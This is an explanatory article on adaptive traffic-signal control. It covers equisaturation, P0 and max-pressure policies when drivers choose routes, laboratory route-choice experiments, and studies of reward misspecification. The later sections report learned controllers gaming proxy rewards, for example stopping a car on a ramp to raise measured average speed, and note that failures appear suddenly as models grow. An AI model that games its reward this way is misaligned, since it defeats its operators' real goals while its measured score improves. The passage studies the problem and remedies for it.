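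The process ends only when both roads are at capacity. If g is the narrow road's share of green, the narrow road can carry 30g vehicles a minute and the wide road 60(1 − g). These add up to 35 when g is 5/6, or 50 seconds of each minute, with 25 vehicles on the narrow road and 10 on the wide one. The junction could carry 60 vehicles a minute, but its capacity is now only the 35 that arrive, and with none to spare, the queues grow without limit.

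The gap between the two degrees of saturation, the controller's own measure of performance, shrinks steadily from 2.9 percentage points to less than 0.2 after twenty retimings. By then, a two-minute trip takes more than sixteen minutes. An engineer who checked only whether the junction was balanced would conclude that it was working almost perfectly.

Part of the first increase comes from the new timings alone. With the new timings and the old flows, Webster's formula gives an average trip of 2.20 minutes, up from 2.11, before any driver changes route. The trip gets longer because balancing saturation does not minimize delay, according to FHWA's guidance. If drivers had kept to their routes, the average would have stayed at 2.20 minutes, because the junction would have been balanced and the controller would not have changed the timings again.

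The result also depends on the signal's initial timing. Suppose each road begins with 30 seconds of green. By the same formula, drivers settle with about 10.8 vehicles a minute on the narrow road and 24.2 on the wide one, and now the wide road is more saturated, at 81 percent against 72. Equisaturation gives it more green, drivers follow, and repeated retiming cuts the trip from 1.25 minutes to about 1. The threshold is just under 33 seconds of green for the narrow road, above which equisaturation shifts green to the narrow road instead. Equisaturation therefore reinforces the existing pattern, whether good or bad. A city that opened a wide bypass beside an old main street could easily start above the threshold, because the signal would already be timed for the old street's traffic.

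### Minimizing delay has the same fault

The same problem arises when the controller minimizes delay directly instead of using equisaturation. Smith's 2009 paper describes two roads, a short narrow one and a longer wide one with twice the saturation flow. Once drivers have settled on their routes, both routes take the same total time, so the wait at the signal must be longer on the short road. If that road also carries more traffic, the controller can reduce total delay at the junction by giving it some of the other road's green time. This shortens the wait on the short road, some drivers switch to it, and the process repeats. Eventually the narrow road has all the traffic and all the green time, and the network can carry only half as much traffic as it could if the wide road had all the green time.

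This can arise from an ordinary starting point, because in light traffic everyone takes the shorter road. The controller adapts to that pattern while it is harmless, then maintains it as traffic grows.

### The P0 policy

Smith's remedy was to have the controller pursue capacity instead of delay. His rule, which he named P0, sets the green split so that saturation flow multiplied by delay is the same on both approaches:

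s₁d₁ = s₂d₂.

The product is called the approach's pressure, and the controller moves green time toward the approach with the higher pressure. If the wide road can discharge twice as many vehicles per second of green, P0 balances only when drivers on the wide road wait half as long as those on the narrow road. The rule therefore favors the road that can discharge more vehicles per second of green, even if few drivers are using it yet.

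In the example with two equally long roads, both waits are 1.11 minutes at the start. The pressures are 30 × 1.11 = 33 on the narrow road and 60 × 1.11 = 67 on the wide one, so P0 moves green to the wide road, whereas equisaturation moved it away. Drivers cannot settle on using both roads, because they would need equal waits and P0 would need the wait on the narrow road to be twice that on the wide one, so they all end up on the wide road. With Webster's formula, the wide road gets about 44 seconds of green and the trip takes 1.12 minutes. The other 16 seconds go to the empty road, because the formula assigns a wait to an approach with a red light even when no one is there.

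Smith, Liu and Mounce (2015), in *Traffic control and route choice; capacity maximization and stability*, extended the result from two roads to general networks by treating red time as if it were a kind of traffic. A road with flow x that is red for a share r of the time has x + sr of its saturation flow taken up, partly by vehicles and partly by the red light. Let the delay at the signal be f(x + sr), rising without limit as the road fills, and let a(x) be the driving time before the signal. Then define, for the whole network,

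V = Σ [A(x) + F(x + sr)],

where A and F are the integrals of a and f. Adding a little flow to a road raises V by a + f, which is the travel time a driver on that road experiences. Adding a little red time raises V by s × f, which is the road's P0 pressure. A driver who switches to a quicker route therefore lowers V, and so does a controller that moves red time to an approach with less pressure. Under the paper's conditions V becomes infinite when any road is full, so as long as the changes are small, drivers and controller together can never reach that point. If there is any combination of routes and green times that serves the demand, P0 keeps serving it. Smith, Liu and Mounce note that no such result is possible for equisaturation.

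The guarantee covers how many vehicles get through, but it gives little information about how long they take. Suppose the short, narrow road takes 30 seconds to drive and discharges 1 vehicle a second, while the long, wide road takes 60 seconds and discharges 2. If drivers use both, the wait on the short road must be 30 seconds longer for the routes to take equal time, and twice as long for P0 to balance. The waits are therefore 60 and 30 seconds, and every trip takes 90. At a demand of 1.5 vehicles a second, giving nearly all the green time to the wide road would cut every trip to about 61 seconds. P0 would not keep that split, because the red light creates pressure on the short road even when it is empty, so P0 gives green time back to it. Trips in this case are about 50% longer than necessary, although Smith suggested in 2009 that a policy that maximizes capacity might also be "quite good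 at reducing delays".

### Max-pressure when drivers choose their routes

The proof that max-pressure control maximizes throughput takes drivers' routes as given. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists among the method's basic assumptions that the share of vehicles turning each way at a junction is constant and does not depend on the signals. When drivers change route in response to the signals, max-pressure control may not maximize throughput.

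Smith, Liu and Mounce constructed an example in which four roads run from the same origin to the same destination through one junction. Road 1 is the shortest and discharges 2 vehicles a second when green. Roads 2, 3 and 4 are progressively longer, discharge 1 vehicle a second each, and get green together. Road 1 must have green for at least 3/7 of the cycle, which limits the junction's capacity to 18/7, or about 2.57, vehicles a second. The table below uses illustrative driving times, with a demand of 2.5 vehicles a second and the green time divided equally.

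| Road | Driving time (s) | Wait (s) | Vehicles per second | Vehicles queuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 1.0 | 60 |
| 2 | 70 | 50 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 3 | 80 | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 4 | 90 | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |

Every trip takes 120 seconds, so no driver has a reason to switch routes. P0 leaves the lights unchanged because road 1's pressure, 2 × 60 = 120, equals the total for the other three roads, 50 + 40 + 30 = 120. Max-pressure multiplies saturation flow by the number of vehicles queuing instead of by the wait. The street beyond the junction is wide and clear, so there is no queue ahead to subtract. Road 1 scores 2 × 60 = 120 and the others score 25 + 20 + 15 = 60, so max-pressure moves green time to road 1.

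Changing the driving times would not help. Drivers use the longer roads only if road 1 has the longest wait, and Smith, Liu and Mounce prove that road 1 then always has the higher score, given its minimum green. The controller therefore keeps giving road 1 more green time, but road 1 can discharge only 2 vehicles a second even if it is always green. For any demand between 2 and 2.57, drivers, queues and lights can never all settle, and the queues grow indefinitely even though the junction has the capacity to serve everyone. The proof uses a version of max-pressure that shifts green time gradually. It also relies on the minimum green, which a city might impose to keep traffic off sensitive streets or to support shops on the main road.

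A later paper, *Traffic control which maximises network throughput* (Smith, Iryo and colleagues, 2019), reached the same conclusion on a different network. It found that when demand is within capacity and drivers choose routes in their own interest, P0 maximizes throughput but a continuous version of max-pressure does not always do so. Two or three constructed networks are enough to show that the published guarantee doesn't hold once drivers choose their own routes, but not how often it fails in a city. In 2024, Smith and Mounce added max-pressure's downstream count to P0, which increased delay in some of their numerical experiments, according to *Adjustment process of decentralised signal control policies with route choices* (Satsukawa, Iryo and colleagues, 2025).

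### Where P0 fails

P0's guarantee holds only when the network can serve the demand. The 2019 paper includes two networks in which, once demand exceeds capacity, both P0 and max-pressure let fewer vehicles through as more arrive. A route that crosses the same junction twice, on two different greens that each have a saturation flow of 60 vehicles a minute, can carry at most 30 a minute, with the green divided equally. If 48 arrive each minute, a queue builds at the first crossing and P0 gives it more green, which sends more vehicles to the second crossing and leaves less time to clear them. With delay calculated as queue divided by capacity, the first crossing ends up with about 58 percent of the green, and only 25 vehicles a minute get out. Smith, Iryo and colleagues fix this by having the controller stop adapting above a set level of demand and keep the green times that P0 gave at that level.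 In this example, freezing the split at half and half would restore the flow to 30.

A second weakness of P0 is that it needs lasting queues, because it uses waiting to keep drivers spread across routes. In the four-road example, the 60 vehicles queued on road 1 would fill more than 400 meters of lane at 7 meters each. The early proofs assumed that queues take up no space. *With spatial queueing, the P0 responsive traffic signal control policy may fail* (Smith, Viti and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the original policy does not maximize capacity once queues occupy the road, even if every street has room for a very large queue. Satsukawa and colleagues report that a modified version of P0 can serve any feasible demand in such models, under suitable conditions.

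A city could also charge drivers instead of making them wait. *Zero-queue traffic control, using green-times and prices together* (Smith, Iryo and colleagues, 2022) replaces each delay in the P0 formula with a price, so that s₁p₁ = s₂p₂. In the example of the 30-second and 60-second roads, drivers would pay the equivalent of 60 seconds on the short road and 30 on the long one, and would choose the same routes as before with no queue at either light. Unlike queues, prices "do not block back" into upstream junctions (slides for *Dynamical queueing, dynamical route choice, responsive traffic control and control systems*, Smith, Iryo and colleagues, 2018). The calculation assumes that everyone values time equally, and the system would need to identify each vehicle and debit its owner automatically. It would also turn a traffic-engineering rule into a road charge, which a city could hardly introduce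 as a technical adjustment.

### More than one place to settle

Even when P0 works as intended, the same demand can lead to different results. Satsukawa and colleagues studied the 30-second and 60-second roads at every level of demand from almost zero to full capacity (2 vehicles a second). In light traffic everyone uses the short road, and near capacity everyone uses the long, wide one. In between, they found a range of demand with two stable equilibria. At 0.97 vehicles a second with irregular arrivals, everyone uses the short road in one equilibrium, and trips take about 83 seconds by their formula. In the other, drivers use both roads and trips take 90 seconds. A third equilibrium between these is unstable, so a small disturbance sends traffic to one of the other two.

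Which of the two patterns occurs depends on earlier traffic, an effect called hysteresis. As demand rises, drivers stay on the short road as long as possible, then spread across both. When demand falls again, the drivers on the long road keep up its pressure, so the signal keeps giving it green time and they have no reason to switch back. Trips are therefore slower after a peak than before it at the same level of traffic. Satsukawa and colleagues suggest guiding drivers back to the short road as demand falls.

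The finding depends partly on the delay formula. The model had two equilibria with Webster's formula and with a formula based on the US Highway Capacity Manual, but only one at each level of demand with the Bureau of Public Roads formula at its usual US settings. The model also assumes that drivers and signals settle fully at each level of demand before it changes again. If drivers take days to adjust, that assumption suits a seasonal rise and fall in demand better than a single rush hour, although navigation apps may shorten the adjustment time.

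Equisaturation has multiple equilibria too, even with two identical roads. Smith's 2009 paper supposes that each road gets slower as it fills, with A minutes added for each vehicle a minute, and that the signal delay follows the second term of Webster's formula. Equalizing saturation then gives each road the same share of green as it has of the traffic. Congestion along the roads encourages drivers to spread out, while the shorter wait on the busier approach encourages them to bunch together. An even division is stable only while total demand is below

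s − 4B/(As),

where B is 9/20. If each road has a saturation flow of 30 vehicles a minute and A is 0.01, the threshold is 24. Above it, any small imbalance grows until one road has all the traffic and all the green, and nothing in the layout determines which. Below it, the even division and both lopsided patterns are all stable. Plotted against demand, the equilibria form the shape of a pitchfork.

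### If drivers and demand are less flexible, or more

Most of these examples assume that drivers keep switching until no one can save time. Real drivers have habits and imperfect information, but the argument requires less switching than this assumption suggests. In the first example, only 4 percent of drivers change route during the entire collapse, raising the narrow road's traffic from 23.6 to 25 vehicles a minute. Smith points out that his argument about delay-minimizing signals holds at any speed of switching, as long as some drivers switch.

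Liu and Smith (2015), in *Route choice and traffic signal control*, modeled gradual adjustment explicitly. Each day, some drivers move from a slower route to a quicker one, in proportion to the time difference and to the number still on the slower route, while the signal shifts green time in a similar way. With P0 and a simple form of delay, they proved that the system comes close to equilibrium in a finite number of days and stays close. With equisaturation, their simulation of a simple network produced the pitchfork, hysteresis and unpredictable behavior; slow adjustment delays these problems but does not remove them.

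After the first retiming, the wide road takes about 65 seconds longer than the narrow one. The process would stop there if every driver on the wide road considered that difference too small to switch roads, because the flows would not change and the signal would keep its timing. This seems unlikely on a two-minute trip, but many people might not notice the difference if the two roads were a small part of a long commute.

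The size of the harm depends more on the assumption that total demand is fixed. Delay becomes infinite in the first example only because 35 vehicles keep arriving every minute however long the queue gets. If people give up trips as delay rises, the queue stays finite. But the narrow road remains the busier one, so equisaturation keeps giving it more green time until it has all of it, and the junction then serves fewer than 30 vehicles a minute when it could serve 60. Average delay among the remaining drivers would understate the loss, because it leaves out everyone who stopped traveling.

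Better signals inside a city can also increase demand there by attracting traffic that would otherwise go around it, as Thunig and Nagel note in *Towards a robust and wide-area traffic signal control for inner-city areas*. They simulated 33,302 morning trips to work in and around Cottbus, Germany, with 22 signalized junctions in the center, and let 10 percent of drivers reconsider their routes in each of 100 rounds. Signals that extended each green for as long as vehicles kept coming gave high and unstable travel times when the researchers reduced road capacity to imitate heavier traffic. That result only weakly supports Smith's mechanism, because Thunig and Nagel trace it to a fault in the controller, which let early phases in the cycle take green time from later ones. A version that capped each extension did better than fixed timings.

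They also tried holding vehicles back when the street ahead was filling up. This cut trips through the center to about 60 percent of their previous number and made travel there faster. Across the whole area, though, the average trip took almost three minutes longer, even in light traffic. Some of this delay came from a crude design in which one full street could turn the light red for drivers heading elsewhere. A controller judged only on travel times in the center would still have scored well.

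## Laboratory experiments: do people re-route as the theory assumes?

The network paradoxes and the signal examples all depend on the assumption that drivers move to a quicker route when there is one. Researchers have tested this by paying volunteers to choose routes on a computer. Each participant picks a route on a simple map, and the computer counts the people on each road and calculates the cost of each trip. The group repeats the trip, usually dozens of times, and participants earn more when their trips cost less. Because the researchers set the cost of every road and the number of travelers, they know the exact user equilibrium, which nobody knows for a real street.

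### Braess's network with paid participants

*Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009) had six groups of 18 American students choose routes in a version of Braess's network. *Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game* (Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues, 2007) describes the set-up. Using a narrow road costs each player 10 points multiplied by the number of players on it, using a wide road costs a flat 210, and the new link is free. Without the link, nine players take each of two routes, both made up of one narrow and one wide road, and every trip costs 90 + 210 = 300 points. In equilibrium with the link, all 18 players use both narrow roads, and every trip costs 180 + 180 = 360.

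Players received 420 points for each trip and kept what was left after the cost of the trip, so the link should have cut their earnings from 120 points per trip to 60. Three groups made 40 trips without the link and then 40 with it, and the other three did the reverse. By the fortieth trip with the link, every player in all six groups was using it, regardless of the order.

This is a fairly easy test of the theory, because anyone who does the arithmetic will take the link. A player never loses more than 180 points on a narrow road, even with all 18 players on it, so the link saves a player at least 30 points whatever the others do.

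Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, made the choice harder. Their network had four routes, and two free links added two more. A new route was now worth taking only if not too many others chose it. Nine players on the new route whose cost rose faster with use would pay 360 points each, compared with 240 at equilibrium. Ten groups of 18 made 60 trips with the links and then 60 without. In equilibrium, everyone uses the links when they are available, and players earn 50 points a trip with them and 100 without. In the last ten trips with the links, an average of 15 or 16 of the 18 players used them, and earnings were about 55 points a trip. Without the links, the same people earned more than 90.

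Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2009), a separate team, got similar results in *Network architecture and traffic flows*, which tested both Braess's paradox and the Knight-Pigou-Downs paradox. Route changes undermined the short-term gain from improving the network in the Knight-Pigou-Downs case and made the loss worse in the Braess case. Traffic came close to equilibrium, with some systematic deviations. Gisches and Rapoport count this among several experiments whose support for Braess's paradox was statistically significant but weaker.

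Aoki and colleagues also asked players which network they wanted. Eight groups of 18 Japanese students made 40 trips without the link, and 83 of the 144 students then said they would prefer to have it. The experimenters added it regardless of the answers, and all 144 earned less over the next 40 trips. In the control groups, average earnings fell from 96 points to 47. When the students were asked again, only 10 wanted to keep the link. The experimenters then removed it, and earnings returned to about 96.

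So the players could escape the bad equilibrium by voting, though not by choosing routes. Trying the link changed many votes, since a majority had favored it beforehand. Among players who believed their pledges had helped pay for the link, 6 of 36 still wanted it at the second vote, compared with 1 of 36 in the control groups. That is weak evidence, but it fits the familiar tendency to stand by a project because of what it has already cost.

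The students were much less sure about real roads. In a questionnaire at the end, they said which of the two networks a city should build, on a scale from 1 (definitely the one without the link) to 5 (definitely the one with it). The average answer was 2.4, not far from the neutral 3.

### Traffic settles but people don't

Taken literally, the theory predicts that switching will stop once traffic reaches the user equilibrium. Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, tested this in 12 sessions with 18 people each, mostly students in Bonn. Each participant made 200 trips, choosing between a main road and a side road each time. Travel time was 6 + 2n on the main road and 12 + 3n on the side road, with n people on the road. At equilibrium, 12 people take the main road, 6 take the side road, and travel time is 30 on both roads.

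The average number on the side road was 5.98 in one version of the experiment and 6.06 in the other, almost exactly as predicted. But the number kept fluctuating from trip to trip until the end, with a standard deviation between 1.5 and 1.9, and about a quarter of the players changed roads after each trip. Players who switched more tended to earn less.

These fluctuations cost time even though they average out. If e extra people take the side road, the total travel time of all 18 is

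540 − 6e + 5e².

When e averages zero, the middle term cancels over many trips but the last term doesn't. With the observed fluctuations, the last term adds roughly 3 percent to total travel time. At the system optimum, 11 people take the main road and 7 take the side road, for a total travel time of 539, so selfish route choice adds almost nothing to travel time here and nearly all the extra time comes from switching. An engineer who checked only average flows would find the roads in equilibrium and miss this extra time.

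Players also switched roads for opposite reasons. Selten and colleagues classed 44 percent of them as direct responders, who tended to leave a road after a bad trip and stay after a good one. Another 14 percent tended to do the reverse, apparently because they expected others to crowd onto whichever road had just been quick. The remaining 42 percent fitted neither description. Only the direct responders behaved as the standard model assumes, yet the mixture still produced the predicted averages. The mixture may have helped, since a group of only direct responders could all leave the slow road at once.

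Mak, Gisches and Rapoport (2014), in *Route vs. Segment*, found the same result on a map with eight overlapping routes, where 18 people can divide into the equilibrium pattern in more than three billion ways. Traffic approached that pattern within a few trips, but around 40 percent of the players were still changing routes between trips at the end of the 50-trip session. At equilibrium, total travel cost in this network would be only about 1.5 percent above the system optimum (a price of anarchy of 1.015), but the observed cost was 13 to 15 percent above it.

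The proofs that signals and drivers can settle together generally assume that both change in small steps. The drivers did not meet that assumption, at least in a group of 18, because a quarter or more of them changed route between one trip and the next.

### When information helps and when it hurts

Better information generally brings players closer to the user equilibrium, though sometimes only after they overreact for a while. Whether it saves them time therefore depends on how good the equilibrium is.

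In *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, Noussair and Qiao (2026) used two roads whose equilibrium is also the system optimum, so any inefficiency comes from failing to reach it. Players in groups of six chose between a wide road, where each lost 1 point for every person on it, and a narrow road, where each lost 2. The best division is four on the wide road and two on the narrow one, so that everyone loses 4 points. Informed players saw how many people had used each road after each trip. Uninformed players saw only their own earnings, which included a random bonus that hid how crowded the road had been. Each of 48 groups made 40 trips with nobody informed, 40 with half informed and 40 with everyone informed, in varying orders.

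| Average cost per trip (points) | Nobody informed | Half informed | Everyone informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 trips | 4.60 | 4.57 | 4.72 |
| Last 10 trips | 4.56 | 4.44 | 4.34 |
| All 40 trips | 4.58 | 4.52 | 4.51 |

These averages come from the *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency* (2025). They leave out the last of the three sets of trips, when uninformed groups had improved with practice. Informing everyone was significantly worse than informing nobody in the first ten trips and significantly better in the last ten. Over all 40 trips, the three conditions didn't differ significantly.

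Noussair and Qiao's simulations suggest a reason for the early loss. Informed players move away from whichever road was crowded last time. This helps if a few of them do it, but when everyone is informed, too many move and crowd the other road. With practice, fully informed groups learned to stay put once they had found the best division between the roads. They had the best division on two consecutive trips 12 percent of the time at the start and 35 percent at the end, while uninformed groups rose only from 15 to 18 percent. Thirty-six of the groups played in China, and the long-run benefit is less certain elsewhere. In the 12 American groups, average cost at the end was lowest with half the players informed, though not significantly.

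Selten and colleagues found a smaller benefit from also telling players the travel time on the road they hadn't taken. These players switched roads less and earned more, probably because they no longer had to try the other road to find out how long it took.

In a Braess network, the equilibrium leaves travelers worse off than they could be, so information that helps them find it does harm. In Gisches and Rapoport's experiment, after each trip, half the groups saw how many people had taken every route and what each route cost. The other half saw only their own earnings and how many people had taken the same route as them. While the added links were open, the less informed players earned 11 percent more because they were slower to adopt the harmful routes. Most of that advantage had disappeared by the last ten trips.

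Players with full information did not tacitly agree to avoid the links, although a few kept to the old routes, perhaps to set an example. Game theory allows for such an agreement when the same people meet repeatedly, because players who can see everyone's choices can punish anyone who uses the links by crowding that person's route.

All of that information arrived after the trip, but Mak and colleagues tested information given during it. Half of their groups committed to a complete route at the start, while the others chose one road at a time and saw at each junction how many people had reached each point. Players responded to these live counts and changed routes between trips less often, 24 times in a session instead of 28. Total cost was 11 percent above equilibrium with live counts and 13 percent above without them. Overall traffic patterns did not differ significantly, so the live counts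 made little difference to a group that already saw full results after every trip.

Road conditions never changed in the experiments above. *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions* (2014) tested two roads whose conditions varied at random, and found that telling participants the conditions before they set out raised travel costs. A city therefore can't assume that publishing more traffic data will shorten trips, even if the data are accurate and drivers use them sensibly.

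### From 18 students to a city

The general finding that people move toward cheaper routes, even when this leaves everyone worse off, probably carries over. It held in the United States, Japan and Hong Kong, with very little money at stake. In Gisches and Rapoport's experiment, 60 points were worth a dollar and only 12 of the 120 trips counted toward payment, so the 50 points that the links cost a player on each trip were worth about 8 cents on average. Larger stakes would be more likely to strengthen people's preference for a quicker route than to weaken it.

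The size of the losses in these experiments doesn't carry over to real roads. The researchers chose road costs that would produce a paradox, and they paid players a fixed sum minus the cost of the trip, which magnifies the effect. In the original Braess experiment, a 20 percent rise in travel cost halved players' earnings. For a commuter with a 50-minute trip, a 20 percent rise in travel time adds ten minutes.

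The results on switching depend most on group size. In a group of 18, each person is over 5 percent of the traffic, so a few people switching on a whim can visibly slow a road. If 18,000 drivers chose as independently as those 18 students, random fluctuations on the side road would shrink from about 30 percent of its traffic to about 1 percent and cause almost no delay. But drivers who hear the same traffic report or follow the same navigation app don't choose independently, so their switches can add up instead of canceling. An app that picks the route also removes the slow, mixed reactions that may have steadied the laboratory groups.

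Participants also lacked a commuter's habits. They made the same trip every minute or two, had nothing else to attend to, and were told clearly what each trip had cost. Even so, habits began to form within an hour or two, as Mak and colleagues found that players were more inclined to repeat their last route in the second half of the session. Stronger habits among real drivers would delay a Braess-type loss, and could prevent it if enough people stayed on their old routes.

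The experiments also fixed demand and the cost formula for each road, both of which vary in a city. Participants had to make every trip, even as trips became more costly, and no signal timings changed in response to their route choices. The experiments therefore support the assumption about drivers in Smith's examples but don't test the feedback between drivers and an adaptive controller.

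## Simulated controllers that maximize the wrong traffic measure

Unlike the laboratory experiments, in which people adapted to fixed roads, simulations of learned controllers use drivers that follow fixed rules and a controller that adapts over many trial runs. These simulations can't show how people would respond, but they can isolate the effect of a flawed objective. Researchers write down the objective they want, train a controller on a slightly different one, and score the controller on both.

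In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine flawed objectives in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and a video game. Four of the objectives concern traffic, and later researchers have kept using one of the traffic tasks to test remedies.

### The merge and the bottleneck

The experiments ran in Flow, an extension of the widely used traffic simulator SUMO. Most of the simulated cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving in which each car goes as fast as it can and slows down when it gets too close to the car ahead. A controller trained by reinforcement learning drives the rest but does not control traffic signals. For each of its cars, it receives the position and speed of that car and the cars directly ahead and behind, then chooses the car's acceleration.

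The simulations use two road layouts. In the merge network, cars on an entrance ramp try to join a straight highway. In the bottleneck network, 1 to 4 controlled cars and 10 to 20 cars that mimic human driving travel along a highway that narrows from four lanes to two and then to one.

The true objective is a short commute with gentle acceleration. In training, the controller collects reward for a proxy instead. Pan and colleagues sort the errors in their proxies into three kinds:

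- **Misweighting:** the proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance. If the acceleration penalty is there to limit carbon emissions, for example, setting it too low undercounts emissions.
- **Ontological error:** the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as low average velocity instead of long commutes as the sign of congestion.
- **Scope error:** the proxy covers too small an area or too short a time. In the paper's example, a city that can't afford to monitor every road measures velocity only on highways, and its controller pushes the congestion onto local streets.

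| Flaw in the traffic proxy | Kind of error | True reward fell | Sudden change as models grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Average velocity replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Velocity measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |

Ordinary signal control has examples of each type of error. Counting vehicles instead of people is a misweighting, and using equisaturation when the goal is low delay is an ontological error. Judging the Cottbus signals only by travel times in the center would be a scope error, which is one form of local objective.

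### Why stopping a car raises the average speed

The merge network with average velocity as the proxy is the clearest case. When a controlled car joins the highway, the cars on it have to slow down a little to let it in. Controllers with small neural networks merge the car anyway. Controllers with larger ones stop it on the ramp so that the highway cars never have to slow down. This raises average velocity because the highway cars greatly outnumber those on the ramp, but the average commute gets much longer because the people in the stopped car don't arrive.

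A controller can raise average velocity while making total travel time worse. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 20 travel at 25 meters per second. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 30, and the average is 19 × 30/20 = 28.5. At these speeds, stopping the car raises the average whenever there are more than five cars on the highway. On a 900-meter stretch, the 19 highway cars save 6 seconds each, or 114 seconds in all, so total travel time is worse once the ramp car has lost more than that. Average velocity doesn't reflect the length of this delay, because a stopped car counts as zero whether it has waited ten seconds or an hour.

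A ramp meter uses a red light to control how quickly cars enter a freeway. If its objective were average speed on the freeway, with no limit on waiting, it could raise its score by holding cars on the ramp.

### Larger models and sudden failures

Pan and colleagues trained controllers of different sizes, varying the number of adjustable parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting. Larger models generally earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In the three harmful traffic cases, the controller switched to a different strategy at some size, and the proxy reward abruptly rose while the true reward abruptly fell. The researchers call this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

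The precision of a model's actions matters as well as its size. Another traffic test kept the model fixed but rounded its acceleration choices to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.

The sudden change is a bigger problem for engineers than the decline itself, because a small model can do well in a trial even if a larger one would fail with the same objective. Engineers can't detect the failure from the proxy either, because the proxy improves when the controller fails.

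The researchers tried to detect bad controllers without using the true reward, which a city may measure only occasionally. Each detector compared a new controller's actions with those of a trusted one that people had checked. For the merge task with average velocity, the trusted controller was a tiny network with four hidden units, and one of the researchers had labeled 7 of the task's 23 controllers as problematic. Given one problematic and one acceptable controller, the detectors ranked the problematic one as more suspicious 53 to 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They did better on the bottleneck task, at 74 to 89 percent, but every detector did poorly on at least one of the tasks.

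### What planted errors leave open

The researchers knew the true objective and introduced these errors deliberately. Their results show that a plausible mistake can do serious harm, but three harmful proxies out of four can't be used to estimate how often a city's own mistakes would do harm. Some proxies are close enough to the true objective to be harmless, as the one with the acceleration error was.

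The simulated drivers are also simpler than real ones. They can't turn around on a blocked ramp, take another route, switch to the train, or complain to the highway department. Real drivers who avoided the ramp would shorten the queue there and add traffic to other streets, so the harm could be smaller than in the simulation or just harder to find. The Braess and P0 examples depend on drivers changing routes, which the merge network doesn't allow.

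If a controller left a car parked permanently on a ramp, an operator would probably notice within the hour and switch the controller off. The experiments are more worrying as a model of less obvious failures, in which the measure improves and nobody is looking at what got worse. For example, traffic on a side street might wait an extra minute in every signal cycle.

### Choosing a reward for a traffic signal

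Even a reward that matches the goal can be hard to learn from. Travel time is the usual goal, but it depends on factors a signal can't control, such as existing congestion, and a change of lights affects it only later. Researchers therefore train signal controllers on combinations of queue length, delay, stops, speed and pressure.

*Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control* (Schumacher, Adriano and Giese, 2023) examines this problem with a different goal, minimizing carbon dioxide emissions at one simulated junction. Every five seconds, the controller chose whether north–south or east–west traffic had the green, based on the positions and speeds of approaching cars. The researchers trained separate controllers on emissions, average speed, queue length, braking, and weighted mixtures, then compared the resulting emissions.

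The controller trained directly on emissions improved only during its first simulated hour and ended with higher emissions than the controller trained on speed. Training on queue length alone also gave mediocre results. Training on braking alone did not reduce emissions, and in those runs a higher reward tended to go with higher emissions (a rank correlation of 0.51). This is probably because stopped cars don't brake, so a controller can avoid the penalty by keeping them stopped.

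An equal mixture of queue length and braking produced the lowest emissions, although each measure had failed by itself. As the weight on either one approached zero, the controller did about as badly as it had with a single measure. When queue length was mixed with speed, however, the controller did well only if queue length had almost no weight. Schumacher and colleagues could explain these results afterward but had no rule that would have predicted them.

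They distinguish two properties that a reward needs. It must be expressive, meaning that a higher reward goes with lower emissions, and informative, meaning that the controller can learn to get a high score. A reward based directly on emissions was perfectly expressive, but the controller could not learn to score well on it. Braking was informative, but higher scores went with higher emissions. Neither the controller trained on emissions, which optimized the right measure poorly, nor the one in the merge experiments, which optimized a flawed measure too well, would give the city what it wanted.

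This is a small study, with one junction, one learning method and about 30 simulated hours of training for each controller in the tests of different weights. A controller trained for longer or with a better algorithm might learn from emissions directly. The researchers got similar results with steady traffic and with a peak that exceeded the junction's capacity. In a survey that Schumacher and colleagues cite, only 7 of 21 studies tested their controllers in distinct traffic scenarios, so this is more checking than usual. The study's results also give a reason to try other weights in rewards like Alsaqabi's for the Kuwait junction, which weights its terms equally.

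### Keeping the controller close to ordinary driving

If designers can't specify a perfect reward, they can instead limit how far the controller goes in optimizing an imperfect one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it works for behavior they have seen. When people drive, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. The paper therefore defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under some familiar way of behaving, called the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a controller trained on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy did.

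In the merge task, the base policy is a model of human driving, and under it speed and commute time are correlated as expected. The correlation breaks down when controlled cars stop on the ramp indefinitely and block it. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the designer never had to consider it. Pan and colleagues had instead measured the correlation across whole runs of their own learned controllers, and found that it was negative for this proxy. The same measure can therefore look sound or unsound depending on which policy was driving when the engineer checked it. In their other tests, some proxies with a clearly positive correlation still led to reward hacking.

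Laidlaw and colleagues train the controller to maximize

(proxy reward) − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²,

where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy, and χ² measures how much the controller's situations and actions differ from those of the base policy. A weaker correlation calls for a larger penalty. The χ² term grows quickly when the controller spends time in situations that used to be rare. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a controlled car is stopped on the ramp 10 percent of the time. If human drivers are stopped there 1 percent of the time, χ² is about 0.8. If they are stopped there 0.1 percent of the time, it is about 9.8.

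The paper proves that if a controller's proxy gain outweighs the penalty, the controller also beats the base policy on the true reward. The table gives the median true reward across five training runs in the merge task, in thousands. The scores are negative because they count undesirable outcomes, so values closer to zero are better.

| How the controlled cars drive | True reward |
|---|---|
| Trained on average speed alone | −57.38 |
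| Like human drivers (the base policy) | −2.28 |
| Trained on speed, with a standard penalty for unusual actions | −1.33 |
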